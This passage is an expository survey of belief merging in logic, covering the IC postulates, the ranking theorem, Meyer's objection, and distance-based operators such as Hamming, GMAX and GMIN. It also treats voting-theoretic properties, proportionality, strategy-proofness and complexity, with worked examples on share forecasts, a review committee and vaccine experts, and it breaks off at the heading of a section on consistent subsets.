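# Belief merging under inconsistency: relevance-sensitive rules and rationality postulates

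## What belief merging is and which rules it should obey

Belief merging is the branch of logic that studies how to combine the beliefs of several sources, such as people, databases or sensors, into one consistent set of beliefs when the sources contradict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a hospital that needs to combine patient data from its separate units. Most of the theory assumes that all sources are equally reliable, so a conflict can't be settled by choosing the more reliable source. This distinguishes merging from belief revision, in which a single agent changes its beliefs to accept a new statement, even when the statement contradicts them.

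### Statements, worlds and contradictions

The standard theory uses propositional logic. Atomic statements, such as "share 1 will rise", are written as letters and not broken down further. Connectives build longer statements from these: ¬p (not p), p ∧ q (p and q), p ∨ q (p or q, or both), p → q (if p, then q) and p ↔ q (p if and only if q).

A world assigns true or false to every atomic statement. With three atoms p, q and r there are eight worlds, and 101 is the world in which p and r are true and q is false. A statement's models are the worlds in which it is true. With only the atoms p and q, for example, the models of p ∨ q are 11, 10 and 01. Two statements are equivalent (written ≡) if they have the same models.

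A set of statements is consistent if at least one world makes all of them true. A statement follows from a set (written ⊨) if it is true in every world that makes the whole set true. No world makes both p and ¬p true, so no world makes them both true and q false. Any statement q therefore follows from p and ¬p. Logicians call this explosion. Ordinary inference steps give the same result, since p implies "p or q", and ¬p then rules out p, leaving q. In classical logic, a patient file that records a penicillin allergy in one place and denies it in another implies both that the patient has diabetes and that the patient does not.

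### Sources, constraints and operators

The field uses the vocabulary of *Logic Based Merging*, a 2011 survey by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, whose framework most later work adopts. A belief base K is the finite set of statements that one source accepts. Where wording makes no difference, a single formula, the conjunction of those statements, can stand in for the set. A profile E is the collection of bases to be merged. The same base may occur in it more than once, so that two experts who agree can count as two. The sign ⊔ joins profiles and keeps repetitions, and ⋀E is the conjunction of everything in E.

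An integrity constraint μ is a statement that the merged result must satisfy, whatever the sources say. In the survey's running example, the co-owners of a block of flats are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, and the constraint is "If we build at least two, the rent rises". If there is nothing to impose, μ is a trivially true statement, written ⊤. A merging operator Δ is a rule that turns a profile E and a constraint μ into one merged base, Δμ(E).

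Merging belief bases by taking their union fails when the bases contradict each other. *On the semantics of merging* (Meyer, 2000) gives an example with two equally reliable financial experts. Let p mean that share 1 will rise and q that share 2 will rise. The optimist says that both will rise, p ∧ q, and the pessimist says that both will fall, ¬p ∧ ¬q. The optimist's only model is 11 and the pessimist's is 00, so no world satisfies both bases. Their union therefore implies every statement, including every forecast about a third share that neither expert mentioned, and gives an investor less guidance than either expert alone.

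Meyer concludes that each expert is probably right about one share, which leaves the worlds 10 and 01. Someone else might reason that one of the experts is right about both shares, which leaves 11 and 00. A cautious investor might conclude nothing and keep all four worlds. All three answers are defensible, and a theory of merging has to specify which it permits.

Merging can also produce beliefs that no source held. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an example with three agents, whose bases are {a, b → c}, {a, b} and {¬a}. The agents disagree only about a. If the merged base keeps b and b → c, it implies c, although no agent's own base does.

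### The nine postulates

The early proposals were particular methods more than general standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baral and colleagues began in 1991 and 1992 by pooling all the statements and selecting maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets to which no other statement from the pool can be added without contradiction. Revesz introduced arbitration in 1993 for cases in which old and new information deserve equal weight. Lin and Mendelzon were the first to state a majority postulate for merging. Liberatore and Schaerf gave axioms for arbitration in 1995, but only for two bases at a time. In 1998, Konieczny and Pino Pérez published a general list of postulates for any finite number of sources, which they extended in 1999 and 2002 to merging under integrity constraints. The resulting list, IC0 to IC8, is now the standard framework, and some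 of its conditions go back to Revesz.

In the table, E₁ ≡ E₂ means that the bases of the two profiles pair off one to one with equivalent partners.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IC0 | Δμ(E) ⊨ μ | The result satisfies the constraint. |
| IC1 | If μ is consistent, then Δμ(E) is consistent | A constraint that can be true yields a result that can be true. |
| IC2 | If ⋀E ∧ μ is consistent, then Δμ(E) ≡ ⋀E ∧ μ | Where nothing conflicts, the result is everything the sources say, plus the constraint. |
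| IC3 | If E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then Δμ₁(E₁) ≡ Δμ₂(E₂) | The same content in other words gives the same result. |
| IC4 | If K₁ ⊨ μ and K₂ ⊨ μ, then Δμ({K₁, K₂}) ∧ K₁ is consistent if and only if Δμ({K₁, K₂}) ∧ K₂ is consistent | When two sources both respect the constraint, the result is compatible with both of them or with neither. |
| IC5 | Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) | A world that two groups each select remains selected when the groups join. |
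| IC6 | If Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) is consistent, then Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) | If the groups have such worlds in common, the joint result contains no others. |
| IC7 | Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ ⊨ Δμ₃(E), where μ₃ is μ₁ ∧ μ₂ | A selected world stays selected when the constraint tightens, provided the new constraint permits it. |
| IC8 | If Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ is consistent, then Δμ₃(E) ⊨ Δμ₁(E), with μ₃ as before | While some selected world survives the tightening, no formerly rejected world comes in. |

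**Consistency.** IC0 holds because the constraint is not negotiable. IC1 guards against explosion, and its condition involves only μ because the operator is meant to resolve contradictions among the sources. IC2 holds because nobody should give up a belief that conflicts with nothing. Only IC2 rules out the operator that ignores all sources and always returns μ, which satisfies the other eight postulates.

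**Independence of wording.** IC3 rests on the idea that a source contributes its view of the world, however that view is written. Methods that select among written statements violate it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Konieczny, one source holds {a, b} and the other {¬b}. The maximal consistent subsets of their combined statements are {a, b} and {a, ¬b}, and a follows from both. If the first source had written the single statement a ∧ b instead, the subsets would be {a ∧ b} and {¬b}, and a would no longer follow from both, even though neither source disputed it.

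**Fairness between two sources.** IC4 prevents an operator from favouring one of two sources. In the shares example, it excludes 11 as the sole result, because that world is compatible with the optimist but not the pessimist. The three answers above all satisfy IC4, because 10 and 01 together contradict both experts, while 11 and 00 together, or all four worlds together, are compatible with both. The condition that both bases respect μ is necessary because, if the constraint is p, every permitted result contradicts the pessimist.

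**Groups.** IC5 and IC6 apply when two groups have each merged their own beliefs and the two groups are then merged together. Suppose one panel's result allows the worlds 11 and 10, and another's allows 10 and 00. IC5 requires the joint result to contain 10, because combining the panels should not rule out a world that both accept. IC6 requires it to contain nothing else, because there is no reason to keep a world that one panel rejected when a world acceptable to both is available. Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare the ideas behind these two postulates with the Pareto conditions of social choice theory, the formal study of voting and group decisions. Under those conditions, if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the group must rank it at least as high.

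The postulates protect agreement on whole worlds, but not agreement on a single statement. Both share experts, for instance, believe that the two shares will move together (p ↔ q follows from each base), yet operators that satisfy all nine postulates can return the answer 10 or 01, which denies this. Meyer defends the answer by saying that the experts judge each share independently, which would make their agreement on p ↔ q a by-product of two separate forecasts. A reader who finds this defence unconvincing can add unanimity on formulas, a postulate that the survey lists separately from the nine.

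**Changing constraints.** IC7 and IC8 deal with a constraint that becomes stricter. If the investor has settled on 10 or 01 and then learns for certain that share 1 will rise, the result must be exactly 10. IC7 is justified because one of the best options is still one of the best when there are fewer alternatives. IC8 is justified because an option that ranked below another cannot move above it merely because a third option is ruled out. Theories of individual and collective choice contain very similar conditions.

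### The ranking behind the postulates

The nine postulates restrict the results of merging without telling anyone how to compute one. A theorem of Konieczny and Pino Pérez fills this gap. Suppose that every profile E comes with a ranking ≤E of all worlds from best to worst, with ties allowed. (In technical terms ≤E is a total preorder: any two worlds are comparable, and if one world is at least as good as another and that one at least as good as a third, the comparison carries through.) An operator can then merge by picking the best worlds among those that the constraint permits:

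mod(Δμ(E)) = min(mod(μ), ≤E)

Here mod(μ) is the set of models of μ, and min picks the worlds that no other permitted world beats. The theorem states that an operator satisfies IC0 to IC8 exactly when it works in this way from a syncretic assignment, which is a rule that gives each profile a ranking and meets six conditions:

1. Worlds that satisfy every base in the profile tie with one another.
2. A world that satisfies every base ranks strictly above any world that does not.
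3. Equivalent profiles have the same ranking.
4. In the ranking for two bases K and K′, every model of K has some model of K′ that ranks at least as high.
5. If one world ranks at least as high as another for E₁ and also for E₂, it does so for E₁ ⊔ E₂.
6. If, moreover, it ranks strictly higher for one of the two profiles, it ranks strictly higher for E₁ ⊔ E₂.

Conditions 1 and 2 give IC2, and conditions 3 to 6 give IC3 to IC6. The other four postulates follow from choosing the best worlds. The chosen worlds lie inside μ (IC0), a finite non-empty set always has a best member (IC1), and when a set shrinks but keeps some of its best members, those are the best of what remains (IC7 and IC8).

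The other direction of the theorem is more surprising, because it derives a ranking from an operator that may have been defined without one. We compare two worlds by merging under the constraint that one of them is the actual world. If only one is in the result, it ranks higher, and if both are, they tie. IC7 and IC8 make these comparisons transitive. Suppose that a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, and we merge under the constraint that allows exactly these three worlds. If c is in the result, b must be too, because otherwise b would have lost to c when only those two were allowed. By the same reasoning, if b is in the result, so is a. The result contains at least one of the three worlds, so it must contain a. Since a stays in the result when the constraint also excludes b, a ranks at least as high as c.

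In the shares example, Meyer's answer corresponds to a ranking with 10 and 01 tied at the top and 11 and 00 tied below them. This ranking determines the result under every constraint. With no constraint, the result is 10 or 01. Under the constraint p, it is 10. If the investor learns that both shares belong to the same company and must move together, the constraint is p ↔ q and the result is 11 or 00.

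The theorem does not specify how to rank the worlds. Distance-based operators, the best-known method, rank them by their distance from the sources' beliefs. Several quite different operators of this kind satisfy all nine postulates, and each of the three answers about the shares comes from at least one of them.

### Merging a single source is revision

If a profile contains just one base, the only possible conflict is between that base and the constraint. Konieczny and Pino Pérez show that merging is then belief revision. If Δ satisfies IC0 to IC8 and K ∘ μ is defined as Δμ({K}), then ∘ satisfies the AGM postulates, the standard conditions on rational revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson.

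One can check this line by line against the six conditions R1 to R6 in which Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the AGM postulates, and which Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2008), in *Compositional Belief Update*, set out in full:

- R1, that the revised beliefs include the new statement μ, is IC0 for one source.
- R2, that revision simply adds μ when μ is compatible with the old beliefs, is IC2.
- R3, that revision by a consistent statement gives a consistent result, is IC1.
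- R4, that wording does not matter, is IC3.
- R5 is IC7, and R6 is IC8 together with IC0.

IC4, IC5 and IC6 have no counterpart here because they compare or join bases, which requires more than one source.

The result therefore depends on whether a statement is treated as a constraint or as one source among others. Suppose an agent believes that an acquaintance, Rob, has no children (¬c), and then hears from Rob that he has a child (c). If the agent treats Rob's statement as a constraint, the result must imply c, and the agent gives up the old belief. If the agent treats it as a second source equal to the first, IC4 rules out that result, because it would be compatible with the base c but not with the base ¬c. The merged base must leave open whether Rob has a child. Revision is appropriate when one party is known to be right, and merging when nobody can say which party is right.

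### Meyer's objection

Not everyone accepts the list. In 2000, Meyer criticized the 1998 version, which had no integrity constraints. Two of its six postulates, KP4 and KP6, are earlier versions of IC4 and IC6. KP4 requires that when two bases contradict each other, the merged base must not imply either of them. KP6 is IC6 without the constraint. The criticism of KP4 also applies to IC4, because a consistent result that implies one of two contradictory bases is compatible with only that base, which IC4 also forbids.

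The dispute began with arbitration, the requirement that merging with n copies of a base give the same result as merging with one. In 1998 Konieczny and Pino Pérez tried this as a postulate and proved that no operator can satisfy it along with the other six. An example with a single atom p shows why. Let D be the result of merging a base p with a base ¬p. D is consistent, so it is compatible with at least one of them, say p. If a second copy of p is then added, KP5 and KP6 make the new result exactly D ∧ p, because D and p are compatible. The arbitration postulate requires the result to remain D. D must therefore already imply p, which KP4 forbids. If D is compatible with ¬p instead, the same argument applies with p and ¬p swapped.

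The postulates could not all be satisfied together, so Konieczny and Pino Pérez gave up the arbitration postulate and later replaced it with one that favours middle positions. Meyer kept it and attributed the conflict to KP4 and KP6, arguing that they exclude reasonable operators.

Meyer argues against KP4 using richer inputs. Each source supplies an epistemic state, which gives every world a number for its implausibility, and the source believes whatever holds in all worlds numbered 0. Suppose one source puts p at 0 and ¬p at 1, a mild preference for p, while another puts ¬p at 0 and p at 5. Adding the numbers gives 5 for p and 1 for ¬p, so the merged state contains the belief ¬p, which is exactly what the second source believed. This violates KP4, but the conclusion seems sensible when one source has only a mild preference and the other is nearly certain. None of the operators Meyer constructs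 satisfies KP4.

The main argument against KP6 comes from the operator that judges each world by the source it contradicts most. In the example of the two share experts, both experts are wrong about one share in worlds 10 and 01, while one expert is wrong about two in 11 and 00, so the operator returns 10 or 01. If a third expert then says only that share 1 will rise, KP6 requires the result 10. The operator still returns 10 or 01, because in both worlds the most contradicted expert is wrong about one share. Meyer counts this operator as a valid form of arbitration, but Konieczny and Pino Pérez do not count it as a full merging operator because it violates KP6.

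IC4 is usually defended as a requirement of equal treatment. Everaere and colleagues say it requires giving neither of two bases preference, and for plain belief bases that seems right. A base records what a source believes but not how firmly, so there is no evidence of greater conviction to justify letting one of two bases win outright. Meyer's counterexample depends on numbers that a belief base does not contain. Where sources do report strengths of belief, Meyer's objection stands and IC4 is too strict.

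The objection to IC6 is weaker. World 10 is exactly as good as 01 for the optimist and the pessimist and better for the third expert. Preferring 10 therefore makes no expert worse off, and an operator that fails to do so discards information needlessly. Delgrande and colleagues summarise Meyer's case as the existence of many plausible operators that violate the two postulates, so its strength depends on how plausible those operators are. Meyer's side did not regard its own list as final either. Years later Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, still described what "rational" merging means as an open question for frameworks that merge plausibility rankings.

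The cases in the following sections test two further questions that lie outside this dispute. The first is whether information about one topic may change beliefs about an unrelated one. IC0 to IC8 deal with whole worlds and contain no notion of a topic. When a source believes p ∧ q and the constraint is ¬p, an operator can satisfy all of these postulates and still give up q as well, even if p is about shares and q about the weather. This happens if it ranks the world 00, where both are false, above 01, where only q is true. Parikh's relevance axiom, a condition from the theory of revision, is meant to forbid this. The second question is how much contradiction to keep. IC1 requires a merged base free of contradiction, so to remove a contradiction, every operator that obeys it must drop or weaken something that a source believed. A logic in which a contradiction does not entail everything would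 make it possible to keep both sides of a dispute on record, but it would lose some inferences that classical logic allows.

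## Three reviewers and three papers: merging by distance

Distance-based operators rank worlds by measuring how far each world lies from what each source believes and then combining these distances. *Beyond IC Postulates* (Haret, Pfandler and Woltran, 2016) illustrates the method with a conference committee deciding on three papers. Let p1 mean that the committee should accept paper 1, and likewise for p2 and p3.

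- Reviewer 1 would accept papers 1 and 2 and reject paper 3. The only model is 110.
- Reviewer 2 would reject papers 1 and 2 and has no view on paper 3. The models are 000 and 001.
- Reviewer 3 would accept papers 1 and 3 and has no view on paper 2. The models are 101 and 111.

The committee cannot accept all three papers, so the constraint μ is ¬(p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p3), which rules out 111. Any two reviewers disagree about at least one paper, so no world satisfies the beliefs of two reviewers.

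### Counting disagreements

The Hamming distance between two worlds is the number of atomic statements on which they differ. The distance from a world to a base is its distance to the base's nearest model. For instance, world 010 differs from 101 on three papers and from 111 on two, so its distance from reviewer 3 is 2.

| World | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Largest first | Smallest first | Sum |
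| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| 001 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 4 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 111 (excluded) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |

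What the committee should conclude depends on how it combines the three columns of distances.

The outcomes with the smallest summed distance are 100, 101 and 110, each with a total of 3. In this example, the sum is the number of objections, counted paper by paper. Accepting paper 1 goes against one reviewer, while rejecting it goes against two. Papers 2 and 3 have one supporter and one opponent each, so either decision on them goes against one reviewer. In the merged base, the committee therefore accepts paper 1 and at most one of the other two.

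GMAX compares the worst-off sources first. It sorts each world's distances from largest to smallest and compares the resulting lists in dictionary order. The world with the smaller first entry ranks higher, and later entries only break ties. The result is 100, which none of the three reviewers wanted but which is the only world where no reviewer loses on more than one paper.

GMIN instead sorts each world's distances in ascending order, so the distance to the best-off source is compared first. Four permitted worlds (000, 001, 101 and 110) satisfy at least one reviewer completely. Comparing the second entries eliminates 000, and comparing the third eliminates 001, which leaves 101 and 110. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) introduced the GMIN operators in *Disjunctive Merging* so that every world in the result would satisfy at least one source wherever the constraint permits.

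The previous section's example of the two share experts shows the same contrast with fewer numbers. GMAX returns 10 or 01, GMIN returns 11 or 00, and the sum keeps all four worlds because each has a total distance of 2.

### Majority and arbitration

Konieczny, Lang and Marquis (2004), in *DA2 merging operators*, set out two further postulates that divide operators by temperament. An operator shows majority behaviour if any group can get its way by becoming numerous enough. In symbols, for any profiles E₁ and E₂ there is a number n such that

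Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ⊨ Δμ(E₂),

where E₂ⁿ is n copies of E₂. The sum has this property. If a second reviewer joins the committee with exactly reviewer 1's opinion, the total for 110 stays at 3, while 100 rises to 4 and 101 to 5, so the new result is 110. GMAX doesn't have it. However many copies of reviewer 1 join, 110 still contradicts reviewer 2 on two papers and 100 contradicts nobody on more than one, so the result remains 100.

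The arbitration postulate favours the middle option, as the shares example shows more briefly than the formal statement. The optimist prefers 10 to 00, the pessimist prefers 10 to 11, and the extremes 11 and 00 tie for the pair. The postulate then requires 10 to rank above both extremes. Konieczny and Pino Pérez replaced an earlier, unsatisfiable version with this one. GMAX satisfies the postulate, but the sum does not, because it leaves all three worlds tied.

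GMIN satisfies neither arbitration nor majority. In the shares example it prefers the extremes to the middle, which is the opposite of what arbitration requires. For majority, suppose that share 1 has certainly risen, leaving only worlds 10 and 11, and that there are one optimist and a hundred pessimists. World 10 is at distance 1 from everyone. World 11 is at distance 0 from the optimist and 2 from each pessimist, and GMIN selects it because it fully satisfies one source. Adding a thousand more pessimists would not change the result, which is a serious drawback of guaranteeing that some source is completely right.

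### Agreement as all or nothing

The drastic distance is 0 if the world satisfies the base and 1 otherwise. With only two values, the sum, GMAX and GMIN all rank each world by the number of sources it satisfies. For the committee, the result is 000, 001, 101 or 110, each of which satisfies one reviewer. The result excludes 100, which GMAX chose under the Hamming distance, because it satisfies no reviewer. It also no longer implies that the committee should accept paper 1, the one conclusion on which the three Hamming operators agreed.

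*Compositional Belief Merging*, by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, uses a murder inquiry to show what each distance measures. Four witnesses saw someone leave a house. The first describes a young woman in a hat, the second an older man in a hat, the third a young man without a hat, and the fourth an older man without a hat. Under the Hamming distance with the sum, the merged base implies only that the suspect is a man, because three witnesses agree on that and the four split evenly on age and hat. The suspect could therefore be a young man in a hat, whom no witness described. Under the drastic distance, the merged base implies that one of the four descriptions is entirely correct, so the suspect could be the woman.

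Everaere and colleagues use both by merging a profile once and then merging it again with the first result as the constraint. The suspect is now a man who is older or hatless, which is more informative than either answer alone. Composition can fail to preserve IC4, the fairness postulate, although it preserves the other eight. The order of the two steps can also matter. With one source at 00 and two at 11, the Hamming sum followed by GMAX gives 11, while GMAX followed by the sum gives 10 or 01.

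The choice between the distances depends on whether partial agreement is evidence. A witness who misremembers a hat may still be right about the suspect's sex, and the Hamming distance keeps that part of the testimony. The drastic distance discards a whole base, including beliefs on topics nobody disputes, when a world contradicts any part of it. But Konieczny and colleagues point out that the Hamming distance depends heavily on which statements count as atomic. They suggest weighting atoms differently when some matter more than others. In their example, also about a murder, a witness is more likely to be wrong about an umbrella than about whether the murderer was male.

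Neither distance causes trouble with the nine postulates. The Hamming operators with sum, GMAX and GMIN all satisfy IC0 to IC8, and so does the drastic operator. By the ranking theorem of the previous section, it is enough to check six conditions:

- A world that satisfies every source has only zeros, and any other world has at least one positive distance. This gives conditions 1 and 2.
- Distances depend on models and not on wording, which gives condition 3.
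- If a model of K lies at distance d from K′, then the nearest model of K′ lies at most d from K, since distance is the same in both directions. That model ranks at least as high, as condition 4 requires.
- When two profiles join, their sums add up. GMAX and GMIN depend only on how many sources stand at each distance, and these counts add up too. This gives conditions 5 and 6.

The last step fails for the operator Meyer defended, which uses only the largest distance. GMAX fixes this by comparing the second-largest distances when the largest are tied.

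### Tests from voting theory

Four different operators satisfy the same nine postulates, so a committee can't choose between them using the postulates alone. Haret and colleagues looked for finer tests in voting theory. They treated the sources as voters and the worlds that the constraint permits as candidates. They examined eighteen properties, fourteen of them new to merging.

Eleven of these follow from the IC postulates, so every operator discussed so far has them. The order of the sources makes no difference. No source is a dictator, meaning one whose view always becomes the result. Repeating the whole profile any number of times doesn't change the result, nor does adding the result itself as another source. One additional source can narrow the result to any part of it. For example, a fourth reviewer who wants to accept only paper 1 would reduce the sum's result to 100. Participation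 also holds, meaning that a selected world that satisfies a newcomer's beliefs remains selected after the newcomer joins. Several well-known voting rules, including Copeland's and Dodgson's, lack this property, so a voter can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining.

The other seven do not follow from the postulates.

| Property | Requirement | Hamming | Drastic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
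| Neutrality | Swapping the names of atoms in the input swaps them in the result. | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet's criterion | The result includes any world that loses no head-to-head majority comparison. | No | Yes |
| Reversal symmetry | A sole winner is not among the winners when every source believes the opposite. | No | Yes |
| Entity resolution | If p and q turn out to mean the same, adding p ↔ q to the constraint admits no world that replacing p by q would exclude. | No | Yes |
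| Independence of clones | Giving an atom a second name leaves the result unchanged. | No | No |
| Monotonicity | A winner stays a winner when some sources make way for others that also select it. | No | No |
| Majority of favourites | The result includes any world that most sources count among their best. | No | No |

Some of the failures are less serious than they look. In the counterexample to Condorcet's criterion, the constraint leaves only 000 and 111. One source believes exactly 111, and the other two believe only that the first atom is false, so two of the three prefer 000. The Hamming sum still selects 111, because 111 differs from each of those two sources on one atom, while 000 differs from the first source on three. An operator that measures the size of disagreements will sometimes overrule a majority whose preference is slight, and someone who chose the Hamming distance presumably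 wanted that.

GMAX violates reversal symmetry in the committee example. World 100 satisfies none of the reviews, so it satisfies the negation of every review, and by IC2 it is also among the winners for the reversed profile. This is awkward for anyone who reads 100 as the committee's shared opinion, since it is a compromise in which each reviewer is wrong about something.

Monotonicity and the majority of favourites both fail because they treat indifference as support. Suppose the constraint is p, one source believes p ∧ q and another believes p ∧ ¬q. Under IC4, the result contains both 11 and 10. Now suppose the second source believes only p, and therefore accepts both worlds. Monotonicity requires 10 to stay, but the two sources no longer conflict, so IC2 gives 11 alone. Haret and colleagues use a similar example to show that the standard operators fail monotonicity, and this version shows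 that every operator obeying the postulates fails it. The postulates give the right result in this case, because 10 has lost the only source that preferred it.

The majority-of-favourites property fails in the same way. If two sources accept two worlds and a third accepts only one of them, IC2 requires the result to contain only the world that all three accept, while the majority property would keep both. Haret and colleagues prove that no IC merging operator can have this property.

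Clones are a more serious problem for the Hamming distance, and one that matters to anyone merging databases with redundant fields. Suppose one source believes p, another believes q, and the constraint requires exactly one of them to be true. The sum operator leaves p and q tied. If we then add r as a second name for p, with p ↔ r in both bases, the world where p and r are true and q is false has a total distance of 1 (it contradicts the second source on q), while every allowed world where q is true has a total of at least 2. So p now wins only because it has two names. GMAX and GMIN give the same answer. The drastic operator keeps the tie, and it violates the property only in that its result also includes the equivalence of p and r.

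### The case for proportional results

GMAX protects the source that stands to lose most, and the sum favours the majority. Haret, Lackner and colleagues (2020), in *Proportional Belief Merging*, object that neither gives a minority influence in proportion to its size. Their example has eight atoms, x1 to x4 and y1 to y4, which can be thought of as candidates for a four-seat board. Three sources want exactly the four x candidates, and a fourth wants exactly the four y candidates. The constraint permits five boards.

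| Board | Distance from each of the three | Distance from the fourth | Sum | PAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four x | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Three x, one y | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Two x, two y | 4 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| One x, three y | 6 | 2 | 20 | 4.83 |
| Four y | 8 | 0 | 24 | 2.08 |

The sum and the drastic operator give the majority all four seats. GMAX gives each side two, although one side is three times as large as the other. None of them selects the board with three x and one y, which is proportional to the support.

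Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which Thiele published in 1895, does select it. The rule gives a source 1 point for the first candidate it wanted on the board, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the board with the most points wins. A further seat therefore adds less for a group that already has several. Moving from four x to three x and one y takes 1/4 point from each of the three majority sources, 3/4 in total, and gives the fourth source a full point.

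Haret and colleagues turned PAV into a merging operator and found that it violates IC2, the postulate that the result is the conjunction of the sources' beliefs and the constraint whenever these are consistent. PAV counts only the wanted atoms that come out true, so making an unwanted atom true does not lower a world's score. If a single source believes x1 ∧ ¬x2 and there is no constraint, the worlds 10 and 11 score the same, and the operator leaves x2 open although no source disputes that it is false. The operator also violates IC4. Haret and colleagues restore IC4 by penalizing larger sets of true atoms, but the modified operator still violates IC2.

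IC2 fails for every operator whose score depends only on how many wanted atoms are true and how many atoms are true in total. Let s(1,1) be the score when one wanted atom is true and nothing else is, and s(2,2) the score when two wanted atoms are true and nothing else is. Consider a source that believes x1 ∧ x2, under the constraint x1. IC2 requires world 11, where both atoms are true, to score higher than world 10, where only x1 is true, so s(2,2) must be greater than s(1,1). If the source instead believes only x1, both worlds satisfy its belief, and IC2 requires a tie. These operators score a source with several models by its best match, which gives 10 the score s(1,1) and 11 at least s(2,2). A tie would then require s(1,1) to be at least s(2,2), which contradicts the first requirement.

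The penalised operator returns x1 ∧ x2 for a source that believes x1 and gives no information about x2. This is harmless in a committee election because all boards have the same size, and Haret and colleagues show that the conflict then disappears and all nine postulates hold. But it is a serious error in a database, because the operator adds a fact that the source didn't supply.

An operator can be proportional and still satisfy IC2. The same paper proposes a harmonic Hamming operator that satisfies all nine postulates. It applies the shrinking points to every atom on which a source and a world agree, including atoms that are false in both. On the board example it scores four x at 8.15, three x and one y at 8.85, and two of each at 8.33, so it also selects the proportional board.

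The two kinds of proportionality give different results when the groups want different numbers of candidates. Suppose three sources want six x candidates, a fourth wants two y candidates, and the board has four seats. Dividing the seats proportionally gives three x and one y. Dividing the agreements proportionally gives four x, because the majority then agrees with the result on six of the eight atoms and the minority on two. Haret and colleagues prove that no operator satisfying IC1 can guarantee both kinds.

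The objection is strongest when the bases contain goals rather than beliefs. Seats can be divided three to one, and a minority has some claim to its share. If three thermometers show one temperature and a fourth shows another, fairness doesn't require giving the fourth reading a share of the result, and the reason to consider it is that it might be right.

### Misreporting and computation

A source that cares about the outcome may gain by lying. With the sum, one of the committee's three selected worlds (101) satisfies reviewer 3. If reviewer 3, who has no view on paper 2, pretends to reject it, the result shrinks to 100 or 101, and the share of worlds that satisfy reviewer 3's true base rises from a third to a half. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, call an operator strategy-proof if no source can ever gain by lying. They measure gain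 by three standards: whether the result is compatible with the source's true base, whether it implies that base, and what share of its worlds satisfy it. The drastic operator is strategy-proof by all three. The Hamming sum is strategy-proof by the third only if the lying source's true base has a single model. By the first two, it is also strategy-proof if there are just two bases and no constraint. Under GMAX, a source can gain by lying even with two single-model bases and no constraint. A source at 001 facing one at 111 gets the compromise 011 or 101, but by claiming 000 it shifts the midpoint towards itself and brings 001 into the result. The drastic operator is no longer strategy-proof if sources also value near misses, judging a result by its Hamming distance from their beliefs. The postulates don't guarantee strategy-proofness, since some operators that satisfy all nine are strategy-proof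 and others are not. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2004), in *On Merging Strategy-Proofness*, accordingly treat resistance to lying as a separate dimension. They add that arbitration operators are more exposed than majority ones, because an operator designed to stay close to every source responds to a change in any single base.

Deciding whether a given statement follows from the merged base is hard in the worst case for all of these operators. Konieczny and colleagues prove that for any operator satisfying IC1 and IC2, this is at least as hard as deciding, for two formulas φ and ψ, whether φ is consistent and ψ is not. In their proof, φ and ψ share no atoms, x is a new atom, and the question is whether φ ∧ ¬ψ follows from merging φ ∨ x with φ ∨ ¬x. If φ is consistent, IC2 makes the result equivalent to φ, so the answer is yes exactly when ψ is inconsistent. If φ is inconsistent, the answer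 is no, because IC1 guarantees a consistent result. For the Hamming sum and the drastic operator, a polynomial-time procedure is enough if it can call a solver for NP problems (such as testing whether a formula is consistent) a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The possible totals are few enough for a binary search to find the smallest one within that many calls. GMAX has exponentially many possible lists of distances, and the known procedure calls the solver a polynomial number of times. The proportional operators of Haret and colleagues are at least as hard as the sum and no harder than GMAX, so fairness to minorities adds little computational difficulty.

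## Four experts on vaccines: merging by keeping consistent sets of statements

Distance-based operators use only the models of each base. An older approach works on the statements as written, pooling them all and then removing just enough to restore consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with four medical experts who assess four vaccines for people over 65. The letter a stands for the statement that vaccine A is effective in this group, and b, c and d stand for the same statement about vaccines B, C and D.

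- Experts 1 and 2 each hold {a, b}.
- Expert 3 holds {¬a, d}.
- Expert 4 holds {a, b → c}.

The pool is {a, ¬a, b, b → c, d}. Only a and ¬a conflict, so there are two maximal consistent subsets: {a, b, b → c, d} and {¬a, b, b → c, d}. The merged base contains whatever follows from both. It therefore implies that vaccines B, C and D are effective, although no single expert's base implies c. Whether vaccine A is effective remains undecided, even though three experts hold a and only one denies it.

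The operators of the previous section give different answers. Under the Hamming distance, the world 1111 contradicts only expert 3, on one atom. No other world does as well, so the sum, GMAX and GMIN accept all four vaccines. The drastic operator accepts A, B and C but leaves D open, because it discards expert 3's whole base, including the undisputed opinion on D. Pooling keeps that opinion but ignores the three-to-one majority on A.

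### Choosing the subsets

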